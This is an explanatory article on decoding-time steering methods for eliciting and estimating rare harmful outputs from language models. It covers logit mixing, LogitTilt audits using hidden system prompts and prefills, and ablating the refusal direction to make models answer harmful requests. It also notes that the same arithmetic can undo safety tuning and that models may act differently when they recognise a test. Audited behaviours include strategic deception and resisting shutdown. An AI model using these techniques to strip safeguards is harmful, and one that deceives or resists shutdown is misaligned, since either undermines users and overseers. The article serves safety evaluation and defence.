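# Building the unsafe distribution for decoding-time steering: prompts, activation steering, small proxies and earlier checkpoints

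## What a second, unsafe distribution is and what it is used for

Decoding-time steering changes what a language model writes by adjusting its output probabilities during generation, without changing its weights. Some methods run the target model, whose behaviour researchers want to measure or change, alongside a second version that is more likely to produce harmful or misaligned text. The second version's next-token probabilities form the unsafe distribution. Evaluators sample from it to find failures that hardly ever appear in ordinary testing, and defenders steer the target model away from it.

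The arithmetic that combines the two distributions is short and changes little from method to method. Skapars and Manino (2026) observe in *BLOOM-WILT* that the methods "differ mainly in how they build the second, unsafe distribution". Their examples of sources include a vector added to the model's internal activations, a logit difference taken from a small model, an earlier copy of the same model, and a different prompt.

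### Next-token distributions and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes an unnormalised score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The decoding program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive generation. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.005.

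Developers train a model in stages and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Pre-training, the longest stage, adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model will continue almost anything, including hateful or dangerous text. Developers then tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses, and safety tuning makes it more likely to refuse or answer cautiously when a request is harmful. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the base and tuned chat versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on a benchmark of hateful statements that a model should not continue. At 13 billion parameters, the base version's output was toxic 70.4% of the time and the chat version's 0.0%.

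### Why rare outputs turn up anyway

That zero came from greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt, so it doesn't measure the rest of the distribution. Softmax never assigns any token a probability of exactly zero.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five safety-tuned models the same 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety tuning). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Repeated sampling also changed how the models compared, as Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B under greedy decoding but ended up ten percentage points below it.

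The counts depend on an automated judge, and small errors add up over 10,000 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% under the same judge puts a rough upper limit on that error, unless false alarms are more common with some models' prose than with others'.

A model produces many more samples in deployment than in development. In an example from Angell and colleagues, each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and a service handles a million queries a day. The expected count is then one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it passes 99.9%. At a billion queries a day, the expected count is a thousand. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event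 Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude more generally that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent in use.

An evaluator who draws 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. If none appears, the evaluator can't tell whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in ten billion. Drawing more samples from the target model takes a lot of compute, so evaluators use a distribution where the failure is common.

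### Averaging probabilities and adding logits

Write p(x) for the target model's probability of token x and q(x) for the unsafe distribution's. A probability average is

(1 − w) · p(x) + w · q(x),

where the weight w runs from 0 to 1. The alternative is to add weighted logits and apply softmax to the result:

score(x) = a · log p(x) + b · log q(x).

A positive b pulls the output towards the unsafe distribution and a negative b pushes it away. Log-probabilities can replace logits here because, in any given context, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and softmax cancels that constant. Softmax does not cancel a difference in scale, so a model whose logits spread twice as wide as the other's has twice the influence. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) reports that earlier work used this as an argument for averaging probabilities.

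Take a harmful request with three possible continuations, and treat each as a single token.

| Distribution | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe distribution | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Equal probability average | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Equal logit average | 0.78 | 0.154 | 0.066 |
| Unsafe logits subtracted, strength 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

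Averaging the probabilities gives "comply" (0.001 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.3505. The target model's probability has almost no influence on this result. If it were one in a billion, the average would still be 0.35.

Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, "refuse" gets √(0.98 × 0.10) = 0.3130, "hedge" gets √(0.019 × 0.20) = 0.0616, and "comply" gets √(0.001 × 0.70) = 0.0265. These add up to about 0.401, so the final probability of "comply" is 0.0265 / 0.401 = 0.066. This result depends on the target's probability for "comply", and if that were one in a billion, the final probability would be roughly 0.00007.

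For subtraction at strength α the usual formula is (1 + α) · log p(x) − α · log q(x). With α = 0.5, each continuation gets p^1.5 / q^0.5:

- refuse: 0.9702 / 0.3162 = 3.068
- hedge: 0.00262 / 0.4472 = 0.00586
- comply: 0.0000316 / 0.8367 = 0.0000378

Dividing by the total, 3.074, gives "comply" a probability of 0.000012, about 80 times lower than under the target model. Most of that drop comes from multiplying the target's own logits by 1.5, which sharpens a distribution already dominated by refusal. That multiplication alone would lower "comply" to about 0.00003. Subtracting the unsafe distribution while keeping the target's weight at 1 would leave it at about 0.0004. A stated strength therefore means little without its formula, and a fair test of a subtraction method should include the target model with its distribution sharpened by the same amount.

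Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe averaging two models' probabilities as coverage-seeking, because the average keeps some probability on anything that either model might write. They describe adding logits with positive weights, which multiplies the probabilities, as consensus-seeking, because a token needs support from both models.

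Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the two distributions are combined again at each one. Averaging their probabilities equally is the same as tossing a coin at every token to decide which version supplies it. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) points out that a token probable under only one model can therefore enter the text, leaving the other model to continue from a context it would seldom have reached.

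Adding logits has a subtler version of the problem. Chan and colleagues combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They scored 200 completions in two ways, by multiplying probabilities token by token and by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities under a prompt asking directly for someone who was both. The whole-completion score correlated with the direct prompt's probabilities at 0.96, and the token-by-token score at 0.09. Token-by-token mixing gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a bland opening word is likely under either prompt however the sentence continues. This is a toy experiment, but nearly all the safety methods work token by token, so their mixing weight is a poor predictor of how often whole harmful answers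 will appear.

### Where the arithmetic came from

Both of the usual precursors are dated, built on models far weaker than current ones. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reduced GPT-2's toxicity without retraining it. The method fine-tuned one copy of the model on toxic online comments (the anti-expert) and another on non-toxic comments (the expert). At each token, it subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by a strength of 2.0, and added the result to the original model's logits. On 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.52 to 0.13. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25 to 32, a modest loss of fluency.

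Liu and colleagues also tried the anti-expert alone, using the subtraction formula from the worked example. Toxicity fell less, to 0.19, and perplexity doubled to 52. They attributed the worse results to a less effective contrast. A model tuned on toxic comments is more toxic than GPT-2, but it also sounds more like a comment section, and subtraction removes both. When the non-toxic expert was included, most of the shared style cancelled because that expert came from the same kind of comments. Anyone who builds an unsafe distribution today faces the same difficulty, because the contrast also includes every other difference between that distribution and the target model.

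A year later, and for reasons unrelated to safety, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. The aim was to get rid of repetition and drift, which are worse in small models. But the difference alone can give nonsense the highest score. In one context, the highest-scoring token had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model. It scored highest because its probability under the small model was tens of thousands of times lower. The method therefore discards every token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the large model.

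That cut-off works well for prose quality but is unsuitable for finding rare failures. In the three-continuation example it is 0.098, which would remove both "hedge" and "comply" before the contrast step. Evaluators need a much lower cut-off that keeps unlikely answers but still excludes gibberish.

### What people do with it

The simplest use is to find failures. An evaluator samples from the unsafe distribution, or from a mixture of it and the target, and reads the outputs. For example, *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, samples from a tuned model after enlarging its logit difference from an earlier checkpoint. Goodfire offers the method only for detection and warns that it overestimates how often undesired behaviours occur.

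Measuring a failure rate from these samples requires a correction. Importance sampling corrects the estimate by weighting each sample by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. In the worked example, "comply" appears in 70% of draws from the unsafe distribution, and each of those draws has a weight of 0.001 / 0.70, so the estimate equals the target model's probability of 0.001.

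Defenders subtract the unsafe distribution to make harmful output less likely, as in *DExperts*. Published attacks use the same arithmetic with the signs reversed to undo a model's safety tuning.

### Four questions for every construction

Whether a construction suits any of these purposes depends on what access it needs, how much compute it takes to run, how it affects capability, and whether its failures are ones the target model would produce.

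*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where they intervene, which affects the access they need. Changing a prompt requires only the ability to send the model input, while changing activations requires its weights. The study classes methods that alter logits as suitable only for open-weight models too. This is slightly too strict, because *DExperts* also worked on a GPT-3 model through an interface that returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

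The extra computation is harder to compare. A second distribution usually requires a second pass through some model for every token, and the amount of computation this adds depends on that model's size. But Si and colleagues found that few of the 27 papers they surveyed measured running time or memory.

They did test capability on eight methods meant to make models more trustworthy. Methods that edit a model's internals often made it less useful, while methods that adjust its output usually did little damage. Steering towards harm may not follow the same pattern. Lost capability matters there too, because an incoherent unsafe version will lead evaluators to underestimate what a competent model could do.

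Realism is the hardest property to establish. Angell and colleagues say the key challenge of their approach is designing an unsafe model that generates the same harmful behaviours as the target. Suppose the target model's rare failure is to begin with a polite refusal and then, after three sentences, give a partial answer, while the unsafe version complies from the first word. An evaluator could collect thousands of harmful samples from the unsafe version without seeing the failure that users will encounter.

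## The same model under a different prompt: BLOOM-WILT

An evaluator can build an unsafe distribution without training or loading a second model. The target model runs twice on the same conversation, once as users would encounter it and once with an added prompt that asks for the behaviour under study. Both runs use the same weights, so the unsafe version has all the target's knowledge and skill. The evaluator needs only the next-token probabilities, but services that return only text don't provide them.

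Skapars and Manino use this construction in BLOOM-WILT, which extends Anthropic's open-source auditing tool Bloom. Bloom turns a short description of a behaviour into a test. A separate language model, the auditor, first describes the behaviour and why it matters, then invents scenarios in which the target model might show it. For each scenario, the auditor plays the user in a conversation with the target model, then scores the transcript.

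Bloom samples the target's replies normally, so it usually misses rare behaviour. BLOOM-WILT changes only the conversation stage, using two components. G-PAIR repeats each scenario several times and shows the auditor its earlier transcripts and scores so it can try a different approach. LogitTilt builds the unsafe distribution and uses it to change how BLOOM-WILT samples the target's replies.

### How LogitTilt chooses each token

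Before the audit, a language model turns the behaviour description into a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed ahead of the conversation. It usually writes a prefill as well. This is a short opening phrase for the reply, and a model that has to continue from it is less likely to refuse. LogitTilt then repeats five steps for every token:

1. The target model computes next-token probabilities from the ordinary conversation and the reply so far.
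2. The same model computes them again with the system prompt and prefill added.
3. The program multiplies the second set of log-probabilities by a strength, β, and adds them to the first set.
4. It discards every token with an ordinary probability below one in ten thousand. Skapars and Manino call this cut-off the naturalness floor.
5. It applies softmax to the remaining scores, draws a token and appends it to the reply in both contexts.

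Step 3 is the usual weighted sum of logits, with a weight of 1 on the target model and β on the unsafe distribution. Setting β to zero gives ordinary sampling. The system prompt and the prefill never appear in the transcript.

Skapars and Manino call this tilt adaptive. The strength stays fixed during a run, but the model recomputes the prompted probabilities after each token, so the words LogitTilt makes more likely depend on the conversation and the reply so far. Their non-adaptive comparison, TokenBias, prompts the model once for words associated with the behaviour and gives those words the same bonus at every step.

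Putting the prompt in the conversation would mean sampling from the prompted probabilities alone, which can give very different results. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reply can open in three ways, each treated as a single token.

| Opening | Target model | Prompted model | LogitTilt, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Subtle failure | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
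| Blatant failure | 0.00001 | 0.70 | 0 |

The prompted model usually opens with the blatant failure, which the target would produce once in 100,000 replies. LogitTilt raises the subtle failure from 3% to 20%, and the naturalness floor removes the blatant failure. Even without the floor, the blatant failure would appear only 0.3% of the time, because the score still includes the target's very low probability for it.

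Other methods amplify the difference between two prompts. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) contrasts a model's logits under a chosen persona prompt with its logits under a default prompt, which boosts words that suit the persona and suppresses generic assistant language. Defenders can also contrast prompts, by subtracting the logits under the unwanted one. But a rule that rewards the difference is poorly suited to finding realistic failures, because it would favour blatant ones. In the table, the prompt makes the blatant failure 70,000 times more likely and the subtle one only about seven times more likely.

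### Why the examples have to be plausible

Skapars and Manino argue that a specific example of a failure is more useful to a developer than an estimated failure rate. Developers can use the transcript to find the cause, train the model not to repeat the failure, or improve a monitor that watches for similar ones. These uses depend on the example resembling something the model would write for a user. Training against blatant failures could leave subtle ones uncorrected.

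Text that a model would plausibly produce by itself is usually called "on-policy". To measure how on-policy a reply is, Skapars and Manino average the probabilities that the unprompted target gives to the reply's tokens. They report both an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very unlikely tokens. If nine tokens have probability 0.9 and a tenth has probability 0.0001, the arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.36.

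Neither average indicates how often the behaviour occurs. Ordinary replies in the main experiment had a geometric mean token probability of about 27%, which gives any particular 100-token reply a probability of around 10^-57. A high average means the wording is typical of the model, but the behaviour can still be extremely rare. For example, one unlikely word can turn a reply towards harm, after which every later word may be probable. The measure also covers only the target's side of the conversation. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that the auditor's scenarios can be artificial, and that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

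### Results on four small models

The BLOOM-WILT experiments used four open-weight models with roughly 3 to 4.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. All are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Seven of the eight behaviours tested were harmful: racial bias, political bias, reinforcing a user's delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception and resisting shutdown. The eighth, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, was a harmless control based on a real quirk of ChatGPT.

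Each test used 100 scenarios with three exchanges per conversation. The auditor, a larger Gemma model, rated how strongly each transcript showed the behaviour from 0 to 10. Skapars and Manino convert the average rating to a percentage and call it behaviour presence. This percentage isn't the share of harmful replies, and a transcript with no sign of the behaviour typically scores about 10%.

The main comparison measured encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. Apart from the single ordinary conversation, every method had about the same running time.

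| Method | What it changes | Behaviour presence | Geometric mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation | Nothing | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Best of eight ordinary conversations | Nothing | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| BEAST-in | User's messages | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| FLRT | User's messages | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| G-PAIR | User's messages | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| BEAST-out | Target's replies | 51.3% | 21.6% |
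| TokenBias | Target's replies | 64.7% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | Target's replies | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT (G-PAIR and LogitTilt) | Both | 100.0% | 40.0% |

BEAST-in and FLRT search for text to add to the user's messages, and BEAST-out applies a similar search to the replies. For methods that repeat each scenario, Skapars and Manino kept one transcript per scenario. They chose the transcripts to score as high as possible while keeping the average token probability at least as high as in ordinary sampling.

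Sampling from the prompted model alone, without mixing, gave a behaviour presence of 99.0%, almost the same as LogitTilt, but the geometric mean fell from LogitTilt's 37.1% to 13.4%. The prompt was enough to produce the behaviour, but in wording that the unprompted model would seldom use. Applying the naturalness floor to the prompted model raised the geometric mean only to 24.2%.

Part of LogitTilt's advantage is an artefact of sharpening, which occurs because LogitTilt adds the log-probabilities of two similar distributions. When Skapars and Manino raised the sampling temperature to offset this, the geometric mean fell to 31.7% and behaviour presence fell to 97.6%. Ordinary sampling had a geometric mean of 27.8% in this test, so the wording of LogitTilt's replies was still at least as typical.

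When a smaller Qwen model was given the prompt and its probabilities were used as the second distribution, behaviour presence dropped to 68.1%. This supports the choice to run the target model's own weights twice.

The same Gemma model chose the transcripts and scored them, which could have inflated the results. Skapars and Manino therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the same transcripts. LogitTilt kept its advantage over the best of eight ordinary conversations, scoring 96.0% against 44.3%. TokenBias fell from 64.7% to 44.9%, so its apparent advantage over ordinary sampling depended on the judge.

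WILT scored higher than the best of eight ordinary conversations in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The size of the gain varied widely between models. Averaged over the eight behaviours, it was 42 percentage points for Qwen, 29 for Phi, 23 for Llama and 2 for Gemma. Some of WILT's gains on Gemma were one point or less, which is within sampling error.

The auditing method also changed which models looked safe. With ordinary sampling, Qwen scored more than 30 points below Llama on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice. Under WILT, Qwen matched Llama on the first two and scored 11 points higher than Llama on dangerous medical advice. A developer relying on ordinary sampling to choose between the two would have picked Qwen for a safety advantage that disappeared under a stronger test.

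### Contrasting two reasoning paths

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) builds the contrast from this text by conditioning a model on two opposing chains of thought and amplifying the difference between the resulting outputs. An evaluator can then test how far a particular line of reasoning pushes the model towards a bad answer.

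Experiments by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, give some independent reason to expect this to work. Replacing the content of a chain of thought changed models' decisions about two-thirds as much as replacing the system prompt did.

The paper applied the technique to a base model and a version adapted to a specialist domain, using tests of safety and factual coherence. Its main finding was that some of the model's safeguards were much weaker than others. Under ordinary conditions, the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience, but it readily wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a specific persona. It did so without any amplification, so the finding is evidence about persona prompts and provides little evidence about whether amplifying the difference between reasoning paths finds failures that prompting would miss.

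### When the prompted model refuses

All these methods depend on the model responding to the prompt. If the model refuses even when instructed to misbehave, the prompted distribution is much like the ordinary one, and mixing them changes little. Skapars and Manino suggest this may explain Gemma's results on self-harm, where no method raised behaviour presence above 50%.

The prefill is meant to prevent such refusals. For Qwen, removing it reduced behaviour presence on self-harm only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.1%. Preliminary experiments suggested a larger effect in other settings, but the paper gives no figures for them.

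Refusal can't fully explain Gemma's low scores, because WILT also reached only 12.3% on the harmless goblin behaviour, against at least 85% for each of the other three models. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma may be harder to steer in general, or less varied in what it writes. This weakens their reading of the WILT results as further evidence that Gemma is the safest of the four, since a model that hardly responds to steering will get low scores whether or not it is safe. For every behaviour, WILT still found several Gemma transcripts with the maximum score, so the low averages don't mean that the failures are absent.

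Before trusting a low score, an evaluator can check for this problem by sampling from the prompted model alone. If the model refuses or ignores the prompt, the audit has tested very little.

### When the prompted model plays a part

A model that follows the prompt may act out a stereotyped version of the behaviour. The prompts can encourage this. For example, the published self-harm prompt asks the model to speak as a character. The target model's own failures might be subtler, such as agreeing a little too readily with a despairing user.

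Skapars and Manino's main answer is the mixture itself, which favours replies that are likely both with and without the prompt. The token probabilities support this, since the prompted model's wording was unusual for the target and LogitTilt's was not. They also had each behaviour's judge score the transcripts for all the other behaviours. Every set of transcripts scored highest on its own behaviour, so the prompts were not simply making the model play a generic villain, though a caricature of one particular behaviour would also pass this test.

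Better evidence comes from comparing LogitTilt with repeated ordinary sampling. In six combinations of model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies they needed before the best one matched a single LogitTilt reply to the same message. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The models could therefore fail as badly without the prompt, which is hard to explain if the failures exist only in the role the prompt creates.

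But the replies that ordinary sampling eventually found were different from LogitTilt's. LogitTilt also gave these replies no higher probability than it gave to earlier, lower-scoring replies from ordinary sampling. So the prompt had made some failures easier to find but not others.

A reader's comment on Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives a simple example of how this can happen. In the example, an unsafe version of the model often calls the user a "numbskull" but almost never a "buffoon", while the target model uses "buffoon" ten times as often as "numbskull". Mixing in the unsafe version therefore reveals "numbskull" and misses "buffoon", the target's more common insult. The unsafe version in the example has altered weights, but a prompt that favours one style of failure would have the same effect.

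LogitTilt's scores are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. On Qwen, LogitTilt raised the score over ordinary sampling by 48 points for political bias and 44 points for self-harm, but matching LogitTilt took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm. An evaluator who judged the two problems by these increases would have thought them about equally common.

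## Activation steering as a way to measure rare harmful outputs

LogitTilt finds examples of a failure, whereas Angell and colleagues estimate how likely the target model is to answer a given request in a way that an automated judge labels harmful. They sample answers from an unsafe distribution in which harmful answers are common, then use importance sampling to estimate how likely such answers are under the target model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe this approach as complementary to research on how often a rare output occurs across varying inputs.

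The unsafe distribution comes from activation steering, which changes the target model's internal activations while it writes.

### How researchers make a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, called an activation, and adds its own result to it. The final activation determines the logits. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on two sets of text, one that has a property such as harmfulness and one that lacks it. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

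v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it).

A steering vector v can be computed as the model's average activation on texts with a property, such as harmfulness, minus its average activation on texts without it. The subtraction mostly cancels whatever the two sets share, so v points towards texts with the property. During generation, the program replaces an activation h with h + λv, where λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and larger values push its next-token probabilities further from normal. This requires no training, but v also captures any other consistent difference between the two sets. If the harmful texts happened to be shorter, steering might shorten the answers too.

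For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues use the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. This direction is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests just before it starts its answer, and it points towards refusing. To make the model less safe, Angell and colleagues remove a fraction of each activation's component along this direction. The steering strength is that fraction, from 0 (none removed) to 1 (all removed).

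The calculation produces many candidate directions from different places in the model, and researchers choose one by testing them on further requests. Removing the chosen direction should make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its logits on harmless ones. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), Angell and colleagues use persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The target model answers the same questions under a system prompt that encourages the trait and under an ordinary one. A judge model discards incoherent answers, answers to the first prompt that lack the trait, and answers to the second that show it. The vector is the difference in mean activation between the two sets of remaining answers. As with BLOOM-WILT, if the answers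 written under the trait-encouraging prompt are caricatures, the steered ones may be too.

Stronger steering produces more harmful samples, but they resemble the target model's own answers less. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that harm falls again once the steering is strong enough to make the text incoherent.

### From biased samples to an unbiased estimate

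Let p(x) be the target model's probability of a whole answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. The probability of harm is a sum over all possible answers:

Q = Σ p(x) · h(x).

Let q(x) be the steered model's probability of the same answer. This model is the proposal, meaning the distribution that the evaluator actually samples from. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

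Q = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, so an evaluator can estimate Q by drawing N answers from the proposal, adding up the weights p(x) / q(x) of the harmful ones, and dividing by N. The estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages to Q.

This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can. This requirement is called the support condition. If the proposal gives some harmful answers zero probability, they never enter the sum and the estimate is too low on average. Softmax satisfies the condition automatically, but discarding unlikely tokens can break it. For example, reweighting LogitTilt's samples would miss any failure that its naturalness floor removes.

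The ideal proposal is

q\*(x) = p(x) · h(x) / Q.

The ideal proposal produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight then equals Q, the target's probability of giving a harmful answer, so a single sample gives Q exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing Q, but it shows what to aim for. A proposal that produces only harmful answers can still give poor estimates if those answers are unlike the target's.

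The three-continuation example from the first section shows how much a good proposal reduces the number of samples needed. The target complies with probability 0.001, and the equal probability average raises this to 0.35. Each "comply" drawn from the average has a weight of 0.001 / 0.35, or about 0.0029. In 1,000 samples the evaluator expects 350 "comply" draws, give or take 15, so the estimate has a relative error of about 4%. Plain sampling would produce one on average, with a relative error of about 100%, and would produce none 37% of the time. It would need roughly 540,000 samples to reach the same 4% error.

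### What unequal weights do to the error

That calculation assumes every harmful answer has the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that covers the general case:

(relative error)² = [(1 − r) + D] / (r · N).

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D measures how uneven the weights are among those answers, as the squared ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. With r = 0.35 and N = 1,000, the error grows as follows.

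| Standard deviation of weights, as a multiple of their mean | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 19 | about 100% |

In the last row, the proposal has lost its whole advantage over plain sampling, even though a third of its answers are still harmful.

Long answers make the weights very uneven, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios at each of its tokens. If every token of a 200-token harmful answer is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal, the answer's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If that answer appeared once among 1,000 samples, it would push the estimated probability above 17, although no probability can exceed 1.

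Most runs instead give an estimate that is too low, because they miss the answers with huge weights, which the proposal seldom produces. In the earlier example, the target's usual insult was "buffoon" but the unsafe version's was "numbskull". An evaluator using the unsafe version would usually see only "numbskull", with small and fairly even weights, and would estimate the rate of insults at about a tenth of its true value. Yang and colleagues warn that checks on the spread of the observed weights can't detect this, because the answers that would reveal the problem are missing from the sample.

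### Keeping the proposal close to the target

One of the two techniques Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights is to average the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target's. With an equal average, the target's probability for a token is at most twice the proposal's. Over 200 tokens, the limit on the weight is therefore 2^200, which is finite but still allows enormous weights. Choosing between the two models once per answer, with equal probability, would cap the weight at 2 regardless of length. Evaluators can also extrapolate from a series of mixtures, but here the mixture serves only as a proposal.

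They can also let the steered model write only the opening tokens and then switch to the target model. After the switch, both distributions are the same, so every remaining ratio is 1. If steering covered only the first 10 tokens of the 200-token answer above, the answer's weight would be 1.05^10, or about 1.6. This suits requests where the opening decides whether the model refuses. It helps less with failures that start late, because the target model writes that part without steering.

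The evaluator still has to choose the steering strength, the mixing weight and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating rare events. In their version it has four steps:

1. Draw answers to a subset of the requests, choosing the settings at random for each answer.
2. Have the judge pick out the harmful answers, and weight each one to correct for how it was drawn.
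3. For every candidate combination of settings, compute the log-probability it would give to those harmful answers, and take the weighted average.
4. Keep the combination with the highest average.

The third step needs no new answers, and it favours settings that match the target's failures over those that merely produce more harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of the target's harmful answers are type A and 10% are type B.

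| Proposal | Type A | Type B | All harm | Relative error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steering | 2% | 60% | 62% | 20% |
| Mild steering | 20% | 5% | 25% | 6% |

The cross-entropy method picks mild steering because that makes type A more likely. The method minimises the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of such a divergence. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out this result for rare events.

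The method can learn only from the harmful answers it samples, so a kind of failure that none of the random settings produces has no influence on the choice. Yang and colleagues raise the related objection that building the steering vector requires examples of the behaviour and tuning the proposal requires harmful samples, and both may be hard to get when the behaviour is extremely rare.

### Results on harmful requests

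The main test used the same five models and the same 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark as the repeated-sampling experiment. In that experiment, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave a harmful answer to 16.6% of requests under greedy decoding and to 99.5% at least once in 10,000 samples. The experiment's 10,000 samples per request served as the reference for judging the importance-sampling estimates.

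Angell and colleagues chose one proposal per model using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 answers to each request. Most estimates were close to the reference. They conclude that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Even with half as many samples, importance sampling detected some risk in more requests than plain sampling did. For every model, the proposal selected by the cross-entropy method had a lower error than proposals with other steering strengths.

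The reference is least precise for the rarest harms, where the method matters most. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A single harmful answer gives an estimate of 0.0001, with an interval from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a range of more than 200-fold. At a rate of one in 10,000, agreement with the reference therefore shows only that the method matches a very rough estimate.

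Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which the reference samples contained no harmful answer. This removed about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, leaving around 56, and it biases the reference estimates upward. If the true probability is one in 100,000, then 10,000 samples usually contain no harmful answer and the request is excluded. When one does appear, the reference estimate is at least ten times too high. The results are good evidence for harms that occur more than about once in a thousand answers, but the experiment can't confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces.

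Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, where they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples as a comparison for their own technique. In three StrongREJECT categories, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But steering had not made harmful outputs more common in the first category, where 2.34% of steered samples were harmful, compared with 2.59% under plain sampling. The result therefore reflects a badly matched proposal and is weak evidence against the method when it is well tuned, though it does show that a poor proposal can leave an evaluator no better off than plain sampling would.

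The same team found that the samples are hard to reuse if the definition of harm changes. They built a proposal for severely toxic stories from a very small story-writing model, and its estimate was within 3% of the reference. When they lowered the threshold to include milder toxicity and reweighted the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had produced too few mildly toxic stories. Their own method samples only from the target model. It makes extra copies of unfinished answers that look likely to turn toxic and divides the weight among the copies. Its error on the wider definition was at most 14%. An evaluator who expects to change the definition of harm may be better off using a method like this than building a new proposal each time.

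### Sycophancy and hallucination

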